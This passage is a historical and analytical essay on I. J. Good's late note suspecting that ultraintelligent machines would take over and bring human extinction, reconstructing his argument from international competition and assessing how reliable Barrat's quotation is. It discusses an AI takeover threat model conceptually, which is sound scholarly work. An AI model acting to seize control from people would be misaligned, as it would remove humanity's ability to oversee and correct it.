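In the one short passage that Barrat printed, Good recalled the first sentence of the 1965 paper, which made human survival depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that he had said this during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings," he added, still writing about himself in the third person. He ended by repeating an earlier remark, that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

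That last remark comes word for word from the introduction to the 1965 paper, except that the original began with "But". A *deus ex machina* ("god from the machine") was a god brought on stage by crane in ancient plays to resolve the plot, and Good was also playing on the biblical line about God creating man in his own image. In 1965 the joke had a technical point. Good had just written that he could not guess how later machines would work, because machines would design them. People would model only the first one, with its neural network, on themselves. The image of a rescuing god also fits his expectation that people would fear and respect such machines, "and perhaps even" love them.

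The same sentence sounds darker after the remark about lemmings. If people rush to their own destruction, a machine made in their image might share their faults. Good may have meant this, or he may just have liked the line. Either way, the sentence is poor evidence of a new belief, since he had held the old one for more than thirty years.

### Takeover and extinction

Good "suspects" that "survival" should be changed to "extinction", but he "thinks" that people cannot prevent a takeover, so he was surer of the second claim. He had spent his career studying degrees of belief and may have chosen the two verbs with care. He gave no probability for either claim.

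Takeover also differs from extinction, because machines could take over every important decision and still keep people alive. In 1965 Good had raised the possibility that the human race would "become redundant", which is closer to that outcome than to extinction. To get from takeover to extinction, he needed a further premise that the passage doesn't contain, such as that the machines would want people out of the way or would use up something people need to live.

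The altered sentence would say that the extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good presumably meant that the machine made extinction more likely, and liked reversing his most dramatic claim by changing one word. Taken literally, though, "depends on" normally means that extinction could not happen without the machine, which is false, since an asteroid could cause it. The sentence also doesn't imply that building the machine would kill anyone. Winning a lottery depends on buying a ticket in the same sense, and most tickets lose.

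The 1965 sentence implies that humanity is more likely to survive with an early machine than without one, and the 1998 version implies the opposite. Good's mention of the Cold War suggests that he may have changed his estimate of humanity's chances without the machine as well as with it. A change in the first estimate alone could reverse the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 1965 he had given humanity a 40 per cent chance of surviving without the machine and a 60 per cent chance with it. If the end of the Cold War had raised the first figure to 80 per cent, he would have concluded that the machine made survival less likely, even though his opinion of the machine had not changed.

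This cannot be the whole explanation, because the rest of the passage is about the machines and why nobody can stop them. Still, it means that his view of machines may have changed less than the change of word suggests.

Good also kept the word "early". If the danger lies in building the machine early, a later one might be safer, perhaps because people would have had time to learn how to control it. The obvious policy would then be to wait, but Good explains in his next sentence why he did not expect anyone to do so.

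### The argument from international competition

Good stated only a cause and a result. The steps between them are a reconstruction, but the most natural one is this:

1. Several countries can build an ultraintelligent machine, or soon will be able to.
2. Each expects a large military or economic advantage from having one first, and fears what a rival would do with one.
3. No country can be confident that the others will stop if it stops.
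4. Each therefore carries on, even if all of them would prefer that nobody built the machine.
5. Somebody builds it before anyone knows how to control it, and the machines take over.

Competition matters mostly in the first four steps, where it explains why somebody would build the machine, and why they would hurry. A machine built in a hurry might still be docile, so Good also needed the fifth step, which rests on the view that control is difficult and takes time to work out.

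The fourth step has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of sensible individual choices that leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of two countries values building the machine alone at 4, neither building it at 3, both building it at 1, and only its rival building it at 0. Each does better by building whatever the rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. So both build, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3 if both had held back.

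The value of 4, however, is right only if the country that builds the machine can control it. If Good was right that the machines would take over, that country would lose along with every other, and building alone might be worth no more than 1. A country that expects its rival to hold back would then do better to hold back too, since 3 is more than 1. Each would still build if it expected the other to, so holding back depends on trust. This is a weakness in the argument, because the more firmly governments believe its conclusion, the less reason they have to behave as it predicts.

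The lemmings look like Good's answer. Lemmings do not really follow one another over cliffs, but many people believe they do, and Good presumably meant that countries would keep racing even against their own interests. They might not believe the warnings, or each might assume that it would be the one to keep control. This is quite possible, but Good offered no evidence for it in the passage, and much of his argument depends on it.

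Rivals have sometimes agreed to limits, which gives some support to the opposite view. During the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The superpowers later limited their missiles too. Good knew this in 1998, and had proposed international cooperation by computer in 1970. But the Soviet Union also signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to make them. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, while a laboratory is much easier to hide. An agreement on ultraintelligent machines would probably depend on how easily other countries could detect the work. Large data centres are hard to hide, but more efficient methods could let a country do the same work with fewer computers.

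A competitor can also slow down without an agreement, to spend longer on making its machine safe. Good's comparison of people to lemmings does not allow for this, but slowing down may not gain much time. If the leader is six months ahead of the next competitor and stops work for a year, and the other carries on at the same pace, the less cautious competitor will build the first ultraintelligent machine only six months later than the leader would have.

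This supports Good's third and fourth steps, because a competitor that stops alone gives up its lead and achieves a limited delay. It does not apply if all the leading competitors stop together.

Rivals may also be less independent than the example assumes. American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of stronger American models. To the extent that followers learn from the leader this way, their progress will also slow when the leader slows down.

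Good's "cannot" was therefore too strong. International competition makes it difficult to prevent the machines from taking over, and it limits what one competitor can achieve by holding back. But an agreement may still be possible, and the fear of a takeover gives competitors a reason to seek an agreement.

### Whether the quotation is reliable

All of this depends on a passage that reached the public through one writer, Barrat, whose chapter is careless about facts. He gives Good's year of birth as 1915 instead of 1916, which conflicts with his own statement that Good died at 92. He places Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park, though Good worked in Hut 8, and says Good was 52 when he moved to Virginia in 1967, though he was 50. Barrat also says the Colossus machines worked on the Enigma cipher, but the codebreakers used them against a different one.

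However, these slips are all in Barrat's own narrative. The note is a quotation, and his quotations seem to be much more accurate than his dates. The same chapter reproduces three long passages from the 1965 paper, and their wording matches the original throughout. Barrat marks his cuts with dots, except in one place where he drops a list of references without marking the cut.

The style also makes it easy to believe that Good wrote the line saying he thinks we are lemmings. Barrat calls the biography playful, and Good's 2004 Virginia Tech curriculum vitae is playful in the same way. It refers to him as "Good", says that he cannot legally prove his childhood discoveries "but he can defend them", and records that he turned down the title of "Most Admired Man of the Decade" because he already had an honour that was "good enough".

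Outside confirmation is harder to find. The award is certain, since both the curriculum vitae and the society's profile list it. But the profile doesn't mention extinction or a takeover, and apart from the award, its latest item dates from 1990. Its text closely follows the biography in the Computer Society's *Computer Pioneers*, first published in 1995. The society apparently reused this older material, which would explain why the profile includes nothing from the 1998 biography.

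The *Computer Pioneers* biography came out too early to confirm or contradict the note. It contains one comment from Good on the future of machines. He wished Clarke's novel had placed Good and Minsky's work on self-generating networks in the 1990s, not the 1980s. He evidently thought Clarke's date was too early, but nothing in the comment suggests he was afraid.

Part of the acceptance speech also survives. The Chilton Computing site, which records the history of Good's old laboratory in Berkshire, published excerpts, and Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* reproduces some of them. Good recalled writing to Turing in 1948 about resonance circuits in the brain and about chess-playing machines. He also remembered jokingly asking an engineer in 1951 whether the Manchester computer would show chess positions on its screens. The excerpts don't mention extinction. However, they are in the first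 person and the note is in the third, so they probably come from separate texts, and we can infer little from the omission.

Pendleton's testimony is stronger evidence. Before she found the biography, she told Barrat that Good had changed his mind, so Barrat did not get the idea from reading it himself. She had known Good for almost thirty years, and Barrat named her in his book, so she could have contradicted him. But she may have been remembering the biography rather than anything Good had told her, in which case her memory and the biography are a single piece of evidence. Barrat does not report any conversation in which Good explained his reasons to her.

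There is no sign that age had impaired Good's judgement. He was 81 for nearly all of 1998, and the statistician David Cox, who knew him, described him as mentally alert in his last years. In his 2013 life of Good for the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, Cox also recalled a joke Good made in the early 1950s. Good said that if he had gone back to pure mathematics he might have discovered something so important that bad people would do harm with it, whereas his work for British intelligence was pointless but harmless. The joke is about people misusing a discovery, not about machines, but it shows that Good could be gloomy and funny at once, so the lemming remark was not necessarily a considered forecast.

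The quotation is probably genuine, but the surrounding text is unknown, so Good may have qualified it. A published image of the page would settle both points. The natural places to look for another copy are the Computer Society's files and the collection of Good's papers in Virginia Tech's library. The statistics department's memorial page links to Good's curriculum vitae, his publication list and an interview with him, but not to the biography.

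Good does not seem to have corrected the sentence in public when he had later chances to. In 2005, while he was still alive, Virginia Tech reissued three pages of the 1965 paper as a technical report. The library's catalogue entry describes the report as a reprint and mentions no correction. Good may have had little to do with the reissue.

### The obituaries and the note's later use

Good died in April 2009, four years before Barrat's book. Most of his obituarists wrote about Bletchley Park and statistics and reported no fears about machines. Virginia Tech's tribute did not mention ultraintelligent machines. The Telegraph's *Professor Jack Good* described how Good and Donald Michie had fantasised during the war about machines that could learn, and mentioned the 1965 paper only for its supposed influence on HAL. Van der Vat, in The Guardian, said nothing about Good's later opinions.

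The exception is David McKittrick, who wrote in The Independent's *Jack Good* that Good mostly saw computers as a marvellous tool "but occasionally suspected that they might ultimately become dangerous". This is the best support for the note from outside Barrat's book, because it came before the book. But an occasional suspicion of danger is much milder than the belief that nobody can prevent a takeover, and McKittrick gave no source for it. He placed the remark directly after a description of HAL, so he may have been drawing on what Good had said about the film.

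Cox's biography of Good, published in January 2013, a few months before Barrat's book, does not mention a change of mind either. Cox had talked with Good in Blacksburg about a year before Good died, but he remembered Good's nostalgia for England. If Good had become convinced that machines would wipe out humanity, he evidently did not make a point of telling people.

Barrat gave the note far more weight, calling it a "U-turn" and "a footnote that turned everything around". He had grouped Good with optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects intelligent machines to bring enormous benefits. He concluded that he and Good both believed the intelligence explosion "wouldn't end well". Good had only suspected this, but the stronger claim suits the argument of Barrat's book. Barrat later used Good's phrase as the title of another book, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

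In one common retelling, with Pendleton given as the source, Good came to suspect that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction. This leaves out international competition, the only reason Good gave for his suspicion. It also makes the words sound like Pendleton's memory of a conversation, but Good wrote them himself in a document that Barrat copied.
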